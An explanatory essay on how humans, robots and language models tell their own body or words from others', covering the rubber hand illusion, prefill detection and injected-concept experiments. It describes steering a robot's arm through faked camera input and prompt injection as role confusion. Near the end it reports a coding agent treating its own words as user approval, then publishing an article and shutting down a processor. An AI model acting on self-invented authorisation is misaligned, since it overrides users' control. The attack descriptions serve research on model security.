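In the early 1960s, the Danish psychologist Torsten Nielsen found a way to make people mistake another person's moving hand for their own. *Visual capture of gait during redirected walking* describes how he asked participants to draw a straight line while looking into an apparatus with a hidden mirror. They saw their own hand on some trials, but on others the mirror showed them the experimenter's hand in the same place, drawing the same line. When the experimenter let the line drift slightly to one side, participants tried to correct it and unknowingly drew their own line towards the opposite side. Most of them discovered the trick only after several trials, according to *Altered sense of Agency in children with spastic cerebral palsy*.

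The comparator did not prevent this mistake, although the hand in the mirror was not doing what participants had told their own hand to do. Such a mismatch can mean either that the hand belongs to someone else or that one's own hand has gone slightly off course. Small movement errors are common and secretly replaced hands are very rare, so an error is much more likely when the hand is in the right place and moves at the right time. In the Bayesian model, the strong prior that the hand is one's own outweighs the small mismatch.

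Correcting the error did not make people aware of it either. In a later experiment of this kind, researchers altered the angle of the movement participants saw. Participants adjusted their hands automatically, but ignored their hand's real path when asked to judge it.

Nielsen's experimenter could steer a participant's real hand without touching it by showing a false error for the participant to correct. In principle, someone who controlled a robot's camera could steer its arm the same way. The false errors would have to be small enough for the robot to mistake them for its own, though the limit would be higher for a robot with imprecise motors.

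Computer graphics now allow finer control. In *Impaired sense of agency and associated confidence in psychosis*, participants bend a finger and watch a virtual hand move. On a quarter of the 240 trials, the hand copies them exactly. On the rest, it lags by 100, 200 or 300 milliseconds or its finger veers off by 6, 10 or 14 degrees. Participants then say whether its movement was identical to theirs. The researchers treat the answers as a measure of agency, but someone could notice a delay and still feel in control of the hand, as people do with a slow computer. Zaadnoordijk and colleagues similarly object that many such experiments test whether people detect a match, not what they conclude from it.

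The motor command still seems to help people recognise their own hands. Zaadnoordijk and colleagues cite an experiment by Tsakiris and colleagues in which participants found it much harder to recognise their hand on a screen when somebody else moved their fingers for them.

### Control without ownership

Kalckert and Ehrsson (2012) designed their moving rubber hand experiment to separate control from ownership. They varied who made the movement, whether the two fingers moved together, and which way the artificial hand pointed. *The Moving Rubber Hand Illusion Reveals that Explicit Sense of Agency* and *Neural Substrates of Body Ownership and Agency during Voluntary Movement* describe the usual results.

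| What happens | Does the hand feel like one's own? | Does one feel in control of it? |
|---|---|---|
| The participant moves, and the artificial finger moves at the same time | Yes | Yes |
| The experimenter moves both fingers at the same time | Yes | No |
| The participant moves, and the artificial finger moves at the same time, but the hand points the wrong way | No | Yes |
| The participant moves, and the artificial finger moves half a second later | No | No |

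The feelings of ownership and agency both need good timing. Ownership also depends on the position of the hand, and agency on having chosen to move. Braun, Thorne and colleagues (2014), working in another laboratory, found much the same for ownership. In *Interplay of Agency and Ownership*, they varied the position of an artificial hand and who moved it, and reported that ownership depended mainly on position.

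*Neural Substrates of Body Ownership and Agency during Voluntary Movement* reports brain scans of 29 people under all eight combinations of the three factors. The left insula and the right temporoparietal junction, which earlier researchers had linked to agency, responded to whether the seen and felt movements coincided, even when participants had not chosen to move. Some of the earlier brain research may therefore have mistaken the detection of a match for agency, the confusion that Zaadnoordijk and colleagues warn about.

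Liesner and Kunde think that people recognise their body by private signals, such as touch and proprioception, which only their own body can produce, as well as by their control over it. Some theorists have argued that control is enough, so that people perceive as their body whatever moves as they wish. Liesner and Kunde reply that people would then perceive nearly everything they see as part of themselves, because the whole scene shifts on the retina whenever they move their eyes. People would also be unable to tell their body from its reflection, which they control just as well.

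Liesner and Kunde suggest that a robot could use readings from its joints or from pressure sensors in an artificial skin as private signals, in place of touch and proprioception, as long as only its own body could produce them. It is harder to say what a language-model agent could use, since someone else could have written any of the text it receives.

### Denying that an arm is one's own

Most of the mistakes described so far involve treating something as part of the body when it is not. Patients with somatoparaphrenia, which usually follows a stroke, make the opposite mistake and disown their left arm. They may say that it belongs to a relative, a doctor or another patient, and they often do not change their minds when someone points out that it is attached to their shoulder. The arm is usually paralysed, and many of these patients also ignore the left side of space or deny the paralysis.

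Losing movement and feeling in the arm does not by itself explain the denial. The arm no longer follows commands, and often the patient cannot feel it, so neither contingency nor private signals mark it as theirs. But many people whose arm is both paralysed and numb after a stroke still know that it is theirs. Nerve damage can also take away touch and proprioception below the neck, and although the body may then feel strange, people do not normally say that their limbs belong to someone else.

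Some patients still feel touches on the arm they disown, and what they feel can depend on whose arm they are told is being touched. In 2002, Gabriella Bottini and colleagues described a woman who believed that her left hand was her niece's. When the examiner said he was about to touch her left hand, she felt nothing. When he said he was about to touch her niece's hand, and touched the same hand, she reported feeling it. Some sensation was evidently still reaching her brain, so a complete loss of feeling cannot have caused her belief.

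Aikaterini Fotopoulou and colleagues reported in 2011 that patients who disowned their left arm when they looked down at it could recognise it as theirs in a mirror. When they looked down again, the denial returned. A mirror shows the arm as another person would see it, so these patients could apparently still recognise it from the outside but not from their own viewpoint. There were only a few cases, but they are hard to explain by missing sensation alone, because a mirror does not restore feeling or movement.

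Researchers who compare patients' brain scans disagree about which damage causes people to disown a limb. In 2008, Bernhard Baier and Hans-Otto Karnath linked disturbed feelings of limb ownership to the right posterior insula, a fold of cortex that receives signals from the body. In 2012, Martina Gandola and colleagues compared 11 patients with somatoparaphrenia to 11 without it who had similar paralysis, neglect of the left side and unawareness of their condition. The patients with somatoparaphrenia had additional damage deep in the brain, mainly in the white matter, thalamus, basal ganglia and amygdala. Gandola's team suggested that this damage cuts off signals from the arm and may also make the arm feel less familiar. Without matched patients, a region linked to paralysis or neglect could look like a region for ownership. But strokes usually damage large areas, and 22 patients are too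 few to separate the effects of neighbouring structures.

Many explanations of the delusion therefore involve two failures. One makes the arm seem foreign, and the other stops the patient from rejecting the idea that it belongs to someone else. If other people with a numb, paralysed arm have only the first failure, that would explain why they may find the arm strange without disowning it.

A person can also disown a limb that works. *Weakening the subjective sensation of own hand ownership* mentions a patient who, after damage to the right temporoparietal cortex, felt that his entire body was not his, but apparently had no difficulty planning or making movements. In the paper's own experiment, the researchers weakened healthy people's sense of owning their real hand and expected this to impair their rapid finger movements, but it did not. These were simple movements, so ownership could still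 matter for more demanding ones. Even so, an artificial agent could control a component well but leave it out of its model of itself, and a test of its skill would not reveal the omission.

A robot that relied only on a comparator would probably disown an arm as soon as its motor failed, because the arm would stop following commands. Most people with a paralysed arm still recognise it as their own, so they must have some more lasting knowledge of which body parts are theirs. Without similar knowledge, a robot could not distinguish its own broken arm, which it should report for repair, from an object lying beside it.

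## Computer players and robots that must find their own bodies

Someone who starts an unfamiliar video game may have to press a key and see what moves before they know which character is theirs. In *Self-orienting in human and machine learning* (2023), Julian De Freitas and colleagues tested this with several simple games in which players had to work out which of the figures they controlled in order to play well. The 124 people who took part played close to optimally. Well-known deep reinforcement-learning algorithms, which train neural networks, can learn much more complex games, but they were far from optimal at this task.

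In *The computational self*, the Yale philosopher L.A. Paul calls this "the avatar problem" and compares it to how people locate themselves as physical agents in the real world.

### How an ideal player would do it

Suppose there are four identical figures on the screen, and each takes one step up, down, left or right whenever the player presses an arrow key. The player's own figure always follows the arrow. The other three move at random, so each goes the right way a quarter of the time. At the start, any given figure has a probability of 1/4 of being the player's. If it then obeys $n$ key presses in a row, Bayes' rule gives

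$$P(\text{mine}\mid n\text{ obeyed})=\frac{\frac14}{\frac14+\frac34\left(\frac14\right)^n}=\frac{1}{1+3\left(\frac14\right)^n}.$$

This is 57% after one press, 84% after two and just under 96% after three.

A player who can watch all four figures at once may be certain even sooner, because one wrong move rules a figure out. The chance that all three decoys have made a wrong move within $n$ presses is $\left(1-(1/4)^n\right)^3$, which is 42% for one press and 82% for two. The player needs 1.8 presses on average.

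Unreliable controls make the problem harder. If the player's own figure follows commands only 90% of the time, a wrong move no longer rules a figure out. Each move that matches the command multiplies the odds that the figure is the player's by $0.9/0.25=3.6$, and each wrong move multiplies them by $0.1/0.75\approx0.13$, so two matching moves more than make up for one wrong one.

The method fails if one of the decoys copies the player's moves. The copy then responds to the key presses exactly as the real figure does, so even an ideal player has only a 50% chance of picking the right one, however many keys they press. To do better, the player would need a signal that comes only from their own figure, such as a vibration in the controller when that figure hits a wall.

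Finding the right figure does not show that a player takes it for their body, and the same caution applies to the babies who watched their own legs on a screen. The games therefore test something closer to the sense of agency than to body ownership.

### Programs that play

A standard deep reinforcement-learning program learns by making many small changes to its network, guided by the score. It has no separate step for pressing a key to test which figure it controls, unless training happens to produce one. This may explain why the task is hard for such programs, though a program trained on enough games with a different figure each time might learn to make such tests.

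In *Reason to Play*, Botos, Kumar and colleagues (2026) compared people, reinforcement-learning programs and language models on twelve small grid games whose rules the players had to discover. In one game, people typically needed 62 steps to win a level for the first time, while a reinforcement-learning program called DDQN needed 23,940. Those figures cover everything the players had to learn, not only which object they controlled.

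A program can also perform badly because of errors in its code. Botos and colleagues found seven errors in the version of DDQN that an earlier research group had used on the same games. One error limited random exploration to two of the six available actions, so the program could not try the others by chance. De Freitas and colleagues ran a different experiment, but any comparison of this kind depends on how well the researchers set up the programs.

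Language models can learn a new game from what has already happened in the text, without changes to their networks. In 2025, *Evaluating Self-Orienting in Language and Reasoning Models* adapted the self-finding task for them. The model has to reach a goal in a grid world without knowing which object it controls. OpenAI's GPT-4o found its own object with near-optimal efficiency. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini both reason at length before they answer, but only o3 succeeded.

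The researchers attribute o3's success to more advanced training methods, such as backtracking, in which a model abandons a line of reasoning and tries another. But o4-mini is also smaller than o3, and three models are too few to separate the effects of size, training and reasoning.

In Botos and colleagues' games, DeepSeek V3.2 solved 65% of levels when it could reason and read its earlier reasoning, but only 18% when it could do neither. People solved 75% under slightly different rules. These scores also reflect planning and memory, so they do not directly contradict the result for o4-mini.

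Botos and colleagues published extracts from one DeepSeek V3.2 run that show how the model worked out which object it controlled. It received a list of objects, named only by colour, with their positions on the grid. Before its first move it wrote more than 12,000 characters, mostly about which object it might be, including the question "Possibly we are the agent?" It considered what would happen if it were the green object or the dark blue one, then chose "up". The dark blue object moved from (6,9) to (6,8), and the model concluded that this was its character.

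One press was good evidence in this game because the other two objects did not move. If decoys moved at random, a single move that matched the press would give a probability of only 57% that the object was the player's own. The extracts come from one run, so they do not show whether the model would have tested further in the harder case.

### A robot in the rubber hand set-up

Finding their own bodies is harder for robots than for computer players because robots' sensors are noisy and their bodies can occupy any position, not just a square on a grid. *Drifting perceptual patterns suggest prediction errors fusion rather than hypothesis selection* (Hinz, Lanillos and colleagues, 2018) tested a version of the rubber hand illusion on a robot arm and compared the results with those from 20 people.

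The people felt brush strokes on their own hand in time with strokes they saw on a rubber hand 15 to 40 cm away. Before and after each session, they used a mouse to mark where they felt their hidden finger was. On average, their answers drifted towards the rubber hand by 13 to 15 mm when it was 15 to 25 cm away, and by 4 to 8 mm when it was further. The answers varied so much that the drift was not significant at any single distance after correction for multiple comparisons, although the average drift for the three shorter distances was.

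The robot had noisy readings from three joints, a camera in its head and 117 sensors in the skin of its forearm. It moved its arm and learned from 46 samples how its hand's position in the camera image depended on its joint angles. Then an experimenter touched a fake arm in view of the camera while the robot's own skin registered touches. When the seen and felt touches matched in time, the robot's estimate of its hand position drifted towards the fake arm, and the drift faded with distance, as it does in people.

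The similarity is weaker evidence than it seems, because Hinz and colleagues used the human data to tune the part of the model that judges whether a touch is in a plausible place. The model's prediction of much more drift at 10 cm would be a fairer test, but they could not test that distance in people. They also gave people only synchronous strokes, so the human results do not show how much of the drift depended on timing.

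It is also unclear whether the people felt much ownership. On a scale from −100 to 100, their average agreement that the rubber hand felt like their own was −5. They agreed more that the two hands seemed to lie closer together (14). Their overall illusion scores were similar at every distance, but the drift varied with distance, and the two measures did not correlate. Hinz and colleagues suggest that their model may explain the drift but not ownership, which they did not measure in the robot.

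### Perception as the correction of errors

The model belongs to a family of theories in which the brain constantly predicts what its senses will register and adjusts its estimate of the body to reduce the errors. Suppose the only unknown is the position of the hand along a line. The current estimate is $x$, the joints report position $p$, and the camera shows a hand at $v$. The estimate then changes at the rate

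$$\frac{dx}{dt}=\frac{p-x}{\sigma_p^2}+\gamma\,\frac{v-x}{\sigma_v^2}.$$

Each term is a prediction error, the difference between what a sense reports and what the estimate predicts. The variances $\sigma_p^2$ and $\sigma_v^2$ measure how unreliable each sense is, so a less reliable sense pulls less. The number $\gamma$ runs from 0 to 1 and sets how far the system treats the hand it sees as its own. The estimate stops moving when the two pulls balance, at

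$$x=\frac{p/\sigma_p^2+\gamma v/\sigma_v^2}{1/\sigma_p^2+\gamma/\sigma_v^2}.$$

Suppose the real hand is at 0 cm, the fake one is at 15 cm, and both senses are equally reliable. If $\gamma=1$, the estimate settles halfway, at 7.5 cm. If $\gamma=0.1$, it settles at 1.4 cm, close to the drift that Hinz and colleagues measured in people at that distance. This is only an illustration, because some value of $\gamma$ will fit almost any amount of drift.

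Hinz and colleagues present this account as an alternative to the Bayesian model. They argue that deciding between one source and two should produce a sudden jump, while people's drift grows gradually over several minutes and stops partway. But an observer unsure whether there was one source or two could average the two answers, and the average would shift gradually as evidence built up.

*A deep active inference model of the rubber-hand illusion* (Rood, van Gerven and Lanillos, 2020) combines the two accounts in a simulation. It sets $\gamma$ to the probability that the seen and felt touches have the same source, calculated from their timing with Bayes' rule. The probability starts at 0.01, changes with each pair of touches and fades between them. The Bayesian calculation determines how strongly the sight of the hand counts when the model moves its estimate to correct errors.

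The combination also complicates the prediction that a robot with a worse camera would accept a foreign arm more readily. If the camera times touches less precisely, $\gamma$ can rise and the robot's estimate will drift further, but if it locates the hand less precisely, $\sigma_v^2$ rises and the estimate will drift less. An experimenter would therefore have to blur time and position separately to test the prediction.

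### From a wrong estimate to a wrong movement

In the same theory, called active inference when it includes action, the brain can remove an error in two ways. It can change its estimate to fit the senses, or it can move the body so that the senses fit the estimate. Rood and colleagues used this idea to explain why people in a virtual version of the illusion push slightly towards the false hand without meaning to.

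The simulated agent had a shoulder, an elbow and a camera between its eyes. It saw a virtual arm to the left of its real arm, to the right of it or in the same place. A ball touched the virtual hand every two seconds. The agent registered the touch within a tenth of a second in the synchronous condition, and after a random delay of up to a second in the asynchronous one. Its estimate of its hand's position drifted towards the virtual hand and no longer matched the readings from its joints, so the agent pushed its real arm in the same direction to remove the mismatch. It pushed less when the touches were asynchronous, and hardly at all when the two arms were in the same place.

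The result depended partly on the neural network that predicted what the arm should look like. Rood and colleagues tried two kinds, and one produced no meaningful force when the virtual arm was on the right. They ran each condition only five times.

*Neuroscience-inspired perception-action in robotics* (Lanillos and van Gerven, 2021) describes a similar result in a real humanoid robot, whose camera tracked a marker on its hand. When the researchers changed where the marker appeared, the robot moved its arm until the marker reached the target. Torsten Nielsen's experimenter steered people's hands in much the same way, so the result supports the prediction that someone who controls a robot's camera can steer its arm.

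Lanillos and van Gerven present this behaviour as an advantage, because a robot that corrects for a displaced hand can also cope with a bent arm or a new tool. Another robot arm with this kind of controller stayed accurate when they raised the gravity in the experiment to Jupiter's, about two and a half times Earth's. A robot cannot easily have this flexibility without also being vulnerable to faked changes in its body, because these can produce the same errors as real ones.

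### Mirrors

Lanillos and van Gerven also describe a robot that recognises its mirror image by its movements. It compares what it sees with what its model of its own body predicts, and treats small errors as evidence that the body in view is its own. Another robot of the same make would move differently, so the errors would be larger. The ideal game player uses the same test, and a close enough copycat should fool both.

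Ziliotto, Beneduce and colleagues (2026), in *MIRROR on the Wall*, gave a mirror test to eight vision-language models (language models that also take in images). Each model controlled a body in a simulated room and saw through that body's eyes. It had to walk to the cube that matched the colour of its body, which it could see only in an unlabelled mirror. In other versions, there was no mirror, a line of text gave the wrong body colour, or up to six other agents shared the room. The table gives the share of trials in which each model chose the right cube.

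| Model | Mirror | No mirror | Mirror and false text | Mirror and other agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 91% | 52% | 14% | 67% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 71% | 14% | 43% | 67% |
| Gemma4 31B | 57% | 5% | 33% | 38% |
| Gemma4 26B | 57% | 10% | 29% | 19% |
| GPT 5.1 | 52% | 19% | 52% | 38% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 43% | 38% | 38% | 71% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 43% | 10% | 33% | 38% |
| Ministral 3 14B | 10% | 0% | 24% | 33% |

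Most of these figures could be off by ten percentage points or more. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest score with the mirror, but it was also right in half the trials without one, when it had no way of seeing its colour. Ziliotto and colleagues attribute such successes to guessing or shortcuts. The mirror raised Qwen 3.6 Plus's score by 57 points, compared with 39 for Claude, so Qwen's results are better evidence that a model can use its reflection.

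The models usually had little difficulty finding the mirror. Gemma4 26B saw it in every trial but chose the wrong cube in 43% of them. When other agents were present, a model was supposed to identify its own reflection by moving and seeing which reflection moved with it. But the agents could share a colour, so a model that picked the wrong reflection might still have gone to the right cube.

The false text had a large effect on some models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 saw the mirror in every one of these trials, yet its success rate fell to 14%, well below its score with no mirror. GPT 5.1 was unaffected. People still experience the rubber hand illusion when they know the hand is rubber, but in Claude Sonnet 4.6 a single false sentence seems to have overridden what the camera showed. Someone might be able to mislead such an agent about its body without faking any sensations.

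The models' statements about themselves were a poor guide to what they had seen. They could give their colour as "unknown", but without a mirror Claude Sonnet 4.6 named a colour in every trial and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 95%. With the false text, Gemini 2.5 Flash named the right colour at some point in 95% of trials but went to the right cube in only 33%. It may have named several colours within a trial, or identified the right one and failed to act on it.

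In the final test, the models explored a cluttered room with a partly hidden mirror and had to state their own colour at the end. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right in 48% of trials, and no other model was right in more than 24%. AI companies have released stronger models since, so these scores are better evidence of how an agent can fail than of how often the best ones do.

### Robots that learn their own shape

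The robots described so far began with a fixed list of their parts. In 2006, Josh Bongard, Victor Zykov and Hod Lipson described their star-shaped, four-legged robot, which builds and updates a model of its own body. Prescott and colleagues list it as a model of the self. The robot starts with no information about how its parts fit together. It makes a movement, records how its body tilts, and searches for simulated bodies that would have tilted in the same way. It then uses the best of these to work out how to walk.

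When the researchers removed part of a leg, the robot's movements no longer had the effects its model predicted. The robot revised the model and found a different way to walk. A self-model represents what has changed, not only that something has, so it could give a robot the lasting knowledge of its own parts that a comparator lacks.

However, a model of this kind includes whatever affects the robot's movements. If someone strapped a weight to one leg, the simulated body that best explained the tilt would have a heavier leg. That model would be right for walking, but it would wrongly include the weight in the body if the robot used it to decide what to repair or protect.

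### What the designers supply

All these systems learn something about themselves, but none of them starts from nothing.

| System | What it works out | What people supply |
|---|---|---|
| Robot arm of Hinz and colleagues | Where its hand appears in the image for each set of joint angles | Joint readings that count as its own, a way to pick out the hand by colour, and a rule for matching touches |
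| Simulated arm of Rood and colleagues | What its arm looks like at each joint angle | Joint readings that count as its own, and the formula and starting value for $\gamma$ |
| DeepSeek V3.2 in the games of Botos and colleagues | Which object obeys its commands | A list of separate objects, a list of commands, and training text that describes games |
| Agents of Ziliotto and colleagues | The colour of their body | The information that they have a body with a colour, and training data that may include many mirrors |

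The designers of the two arms decided in advance which signals come from the body, and the Bayesian theory of ownership also assumes that this is already known. DeepSeek V3.2 came closest to finding its body unaided, since nobody had told it that it was one of the objects, let alone which one. But the software around it had already separated its commands from the rest of the text. Without that separation, the model could not have checked whether an object had followed a command.

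Lanillos and van Gerven list four questions for a robot: where is my body, how should I move it, is this me, and did I do it? They treat the first two largely as problems of estimation and control, and report a basic answer to the third. On the fourth, they wrote in 2021 that no computational model could properly reproduce the human sense of having caused something. The language models in the grid games state which changes they caused, but they may do so correctly just by comparing two lists of positions.

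### Ownership without a physical body

In 2025 the philosopher Shuqin Ma proposed in *Embodiment without Body* that software could have a form of body ownership too. Ma defines a body as whatever forms the boundary through which an agent and its surroundings affect each other, so a body could be virtual. On this view, an agent needs a model of the world, a model of itself, and something like a comparator to detect errors, which the agent would use to correct both models.

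Ma distinguishes functional ownership, which consists of abilities, from felt ownership, which would require consciousness. The abilities include telling the body from its surroundings, using it well, adapting to damage, working out which signals come from it and perhaps protecting it. Experiments can therefore test part of the proposal. Ziliotto and colleagues' agents sometimes attributed a reflection to themselves, and Bongard and colleagues' robot adapted to damage. But neither experiment tested whether the system would protect its body, and Ma accepts that current systems lack even full functional ownership.

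The main difficulty with Ma's definition of a body is that it may include too much. A language-model agent affects the world through a command line, a web browser and other companies' servers, and all of them could count as parts of its body. If an agent's body is whatever it acts through, there is little room for the agent to mistake something else for part of its body, as people do in the rubber hand illusion.

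Ma also considers an agent with only one sense, in a world that contains nothing else to sense. Ma doubts that this perfect fit between agent and world would be enough for ownership. The agent would still have to use a single stream of signals to distinguish the changes it had caused from those that came from outside. A language model that receives only text is in much the same position.

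## Language models and the words they count as their own

The software around a language model gives it everything, including its own earlier words, as one sequence of text, with each part labeled by source. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) distinguishes five standard labels: the developer's instructions, the user, the model's private reasoning, its reply to the user, and tool results. The labels also set how much authority each part has. For example, a model should carry out a user's request but treat a request on a web page only as information.

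People can feel their lips and tongue move when they speak. When a language model produces a word, the software running it adds the word to the sequence, and the model reads it back as it would read anyone else's. The software can also add a word that the model did not choose and label it as the model's own. Researchers call this prefilling and use it to train and test models.

The model does have one possible private signal, the activity its network produces at each position in the text to predict the next word. The software stores part of this activity, and the model can use it later. If the model compares a word in its answer with what it had predicted at that position, it has something like the comparator that may help people recognise their own movements, with the stored activity serving as the efference copy.

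### A word the model did not choose

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, tested whether models make this comparison. Lindsey gave a model a sentence, such as "The old clock on the wall ticked loudly", and asked what word it thought of. Lindsey then filled in a randomly chosen word, such as "bread", in place of the model's answer and asked whether the model had meant to say it or whether it was an accident. The models typically replied that it was an accident.

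This was correct, but anyone reading the conversation could have guessed it, because bread has nothing to do with clocks. To find out whether the model was also using its earlier activity, Lindsey changed that activity and left the text alone. Lindsey first recorded the model's activity just before it answered a request to talk about bread, then subtracted its average activity for 100 other words. The difference, $v$, is a pattern that represents bread. Lindsey added this pattern to the activity $h$ at one layer of the network while the model read the sentence about the clock:

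$$h' = h + \alpha v,$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength. The model's activity now contained a trace of bread from before the word appeared in its answer. With this trace, the model disowned "bread" less often. When it accepted the word, it made up an explanation for having thought of it. In one case it noticed that its explanation was bizarre and retreated from it, but Lindsey did not count replies like that as disowning the word.

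Lindsey tested 50 pairs of sentences and words in nine Claude models, and used another model to classify the replies. Adding the matching concept made the models disown the word less often than adding an unrelated concept did, so disturbing the network could not alone explain the effect. Adding the concept after the word, while the model read the question about it, had no similar effect. Lindsey also checked whether the added pattern had overwritten the sentence by measuring how often the model could still copy it out. The effect was strongest in Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable models tested. In Opus 4.1, it peaked slightly over halfway through the network's layers.

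The result fits the comparator account well. The model disowned a word that did not match its earlier activity, and accepted the same word more often once Lindsey created a match. Most experiments on people create a match by changing what participants see or feel. Lindsey instead changed the record of what the model had been about to say, so a false intention led the model to accept a word that was not its own.

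However, the added pattern may have made bread seem relevant to the sentence, even if the model could still copy the sentence correctly. The model might then have judged "bread" a reasonable answer without checking whether it had planned to give it. Lindsey also used only one form of the question, and this kind of interference doesn't occur in ordinary use.

### Plans and surprises

In *From Simulation to Enaction*, Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026) ran a related test on Llama-3.1-70B, a model whose internal activity anyone can study. They paired open questions, such as a request to think of a food and explain why it is interesting, with specific ones, such as a request to describe haggis. The model tended to choose the same topic each time it answered a given open question, which suggests that it had largely settled on one before writing anything.

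The researchers then began the answer to the open question with "Haggis is" and asked the model whether someone else had written the opening. On the five topics where short openings reliably triggered detection, the model gave a probability of 56 to 99% that someone had. When the researchers replaced the stored activity from the open question with activity from the specific question, the probability fell below 1% for four topics and to 16% for the fifth.

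They could also produce the opposite mistake. When the model had freely chosen a topic, they replaced its stored activity with activity from a question about a different topic. For each of the eight topics, there was some point at which this replacement led the model to disown an answer it had written.

Asvin G. and Lindsey interpret the stored activity as the model's intention, but that activity also represents the question. After the replacement, the model may have been comparing an answer about pizza with a question about haggis, a mismatch any reader would notice without knowing what the model had planned. Lindsey's first experiment better separates the intention from the question, because the question and the sentence stayed the same. The most useful evidence in the second experiment comes from before the replacement. Haggis is an acceptable answer to the open question, so the model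 must have used something other than a mismatch with the question to detect the opening, though it may only have noticed that haggis is an unusual choice.

The researchers also looked for signs of recognition that do not depend on asking the model anything. If the model gives each possible next word $w$ a probability $p_w$, its uncertainty, or entropy, is

$$H=-\sum_w p_w\ln p_w,$$

and its surprise at the word that arrives is $S=-\ln p_w$. When the model picks its own words according to these probabilities, $S$ averages exactly $H$. Suppose it gives "time" a probability of 90% and each of 100 other words, including "bread", a probability of 0.1%. Then $H$ is about 0.8, while $S$ is 0.1 for "time" and 6.9 for "bread".

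A surprising word is therefore evidence that someone else chose it, but not proof. In this example, the model itself would pick one of the 100 unlikely words one time in ten, and that word would be just as surprising. People have the same problem with their hands, which do not always go exactly where they intended. A long run of words is better evidence than a single word, just as a long series of key presses is better evidence of which game character is one's own.

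Asvin G. and Lindsey had five models from different companies read one another's answers to the same 20 questions. Each model was less uncertain about the next word when it read its own answer than when it read any other model's. Because this was true of all five models, it cannot be explained by one model's answers being easy for every model to predict. The effect was absent in models with about 2 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) and largest in those with about 70 billion.

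Adding the internal pattern for surprise to Llama's activity increased its uncertainty, so surprise probably contributes to the effect. But the model did not seem to use this pattern to judge whether someone had prefilled its answer. When the researchers divided the effect of the replaced activity into a part that involved surprise and a part that did not, only the second part changed the model's verdict. A model may therefore use one process to respond differently to its own text and another to report whether the text is its own, much as a person's hand can drift towards a rubber hand that does not feel like theirs.

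### Detecting that something is odd

In a different experiment, which other researchers have repeated, Lindsey told the model that a researcher might insert a "thought" into its activity and asked whether it detected one. At the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and correctly named the inserted concept in about 20% of trials. The ordinary Claude models reported no inserted thoughts in 100 trials without one.

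Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, tested whether two large open models could detect an inserted thought, using 821 concepts. Depending on the layer, Qwen3-235B reported an inserted thought in 4 to 54% of its usable replies, and Llama 3.1 405B in 4 to 32%. Neither model reported one in the 30 to 50 trials without an insertion. But the models named the right concept at most 14% of the time, and about three quarters of Qwen's wrong guesses were "apple". Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual, then guess what it is.

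Inserting a concept can also make a model agree with other strange claims about itself. At one setting, Qwen reported in 29% of trials that it felt as though it had hands. It reported inserted thoughts more often at that setting, so a general tendency to agree does not explain the whole result.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, added a condition in which they left the model's internal activity unchanged and wrote in the prompt that it was obsessed with a certain concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B often reported an inserted thought here too. When the researchers let the models choose between an altered prompt, altered activity and no alteration, neither model could reliably distinguish the first two. The models' success in the simpler test could therefore come from a general sensitivity to anything irregular.

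These results weaken the claim that models can inspect their own thoughts, but they do not explain Lindsey's experiment with the prefilled word. If the models had only been detecting oddity, adding a pattern to their activity should have made them more likely to disown the word. Instead, they became less likely to disown it, especially when the pattern matched the word. They must have been sensitive to how well the word fitted their earlier activity.

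*Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, a 2026 paper by Wang, Mahajan and colleagues for the UK AI Security Institute, found that leading models can sometimes notice when someone has altered their earlier messages. This sensitivity need not involve any idea of having said the words. Singh and colleagues describe a simple program that prints "my activations were altered" whenever a certain number exceeds a threshold. The program could be accurate without monitoring itself in any richer sense. Zaadnoordijk and colleagues made the same point about robots that filter out the noise of their own motors.

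### Style and labels

The labels in the text should make much of this inference unnecessary. To find out how far models rely on the labels, Ye and colleagues took passages of ordinary web text and put each one under all five labels in turn. They then trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to identify the label. Because the passages were identical under every label, the probe could learn only how the labels changed the activity.

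They then applied the probe to gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, as it processed a conversation about gardening. The conversation included the user's questions, the model's private reasoning and its replies. The table gives the probe's average probability that the model represented the reasoning passages as its own reasoning.

| Labels on the conversation | Probability for the reasoning passages |
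|---|---|
| Correct labels | 85% |
| No labels | 83% |
| Everything labelled as the user's | 85% |

With correct labels, the probe gave the user's words only a 3% probability of being the model's reasoning and the model's replies 5%, so it could distinguish reasoning from other text. Removing or falsifying the labels made almost no difference. Even when the label attributed the reasoning to the user, the probe gave only a 2% probability that the model represented it as the user's text. Style mattered much more than the label, so a model can mistake text that imitates its reasoning for its own.

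This result is roughly comparable to the rubber hand illusion, in which people can accept a rubber hand that looks right even though proprioception places their own hand elsewhere. The label is the closest thing in the text to a private signal like proprioception, because the software is supposed to control it, while style is more like the look of a hand. The model in this experiment relied more on style than on the label, which should have settled where the text came from.

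Ye and colleagues labelled the reasoning in the conversation as the user's, although its style correctly indicated that a model had written it. For security, the model should have followed the label, but its internal representation was arguably correct about who wrote the text. To test authorship directly, the researchers would need to compare the model's own reasoning with similar reasoning from another model.

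Labels also have more influence in Asvin G. and Lindsey's measurements. They examined OLMo-3, whose developers have published versions from successive stages of training. The version trained only to predict text responded to its own writing much as it did to other models' writing. After the next stage, which trained it on examples of good replies, the model recognised its own writing, but only when that writing was labelled as the model's reply. Later training extended this recognition to text labelled as the user's and to text with no label.

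### Taking its own words for the user's

A model can also make the opposite mistake and attribute its own words to someone else. In *The worst bug I've seen so far in Claude Code*, Dwyer describes asking Anthropic's coding agent to preview an article and list its five worst errors. The agent found five typos, then wrote, "Those are all intentional actually, leave them as is. Please deploy." It published the article with the typos. When Dwyer questioned this, the agent replied, "Ha, no that was your message!"

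*Claude mixes up who said what* (Dwyer, 2026) collects similar reports from other users. In one, Claude wrote an instruction to shut down a rented processor and then insisted that the user had given it. In another, it asked whether it should save its progress and treated its own question as approval.

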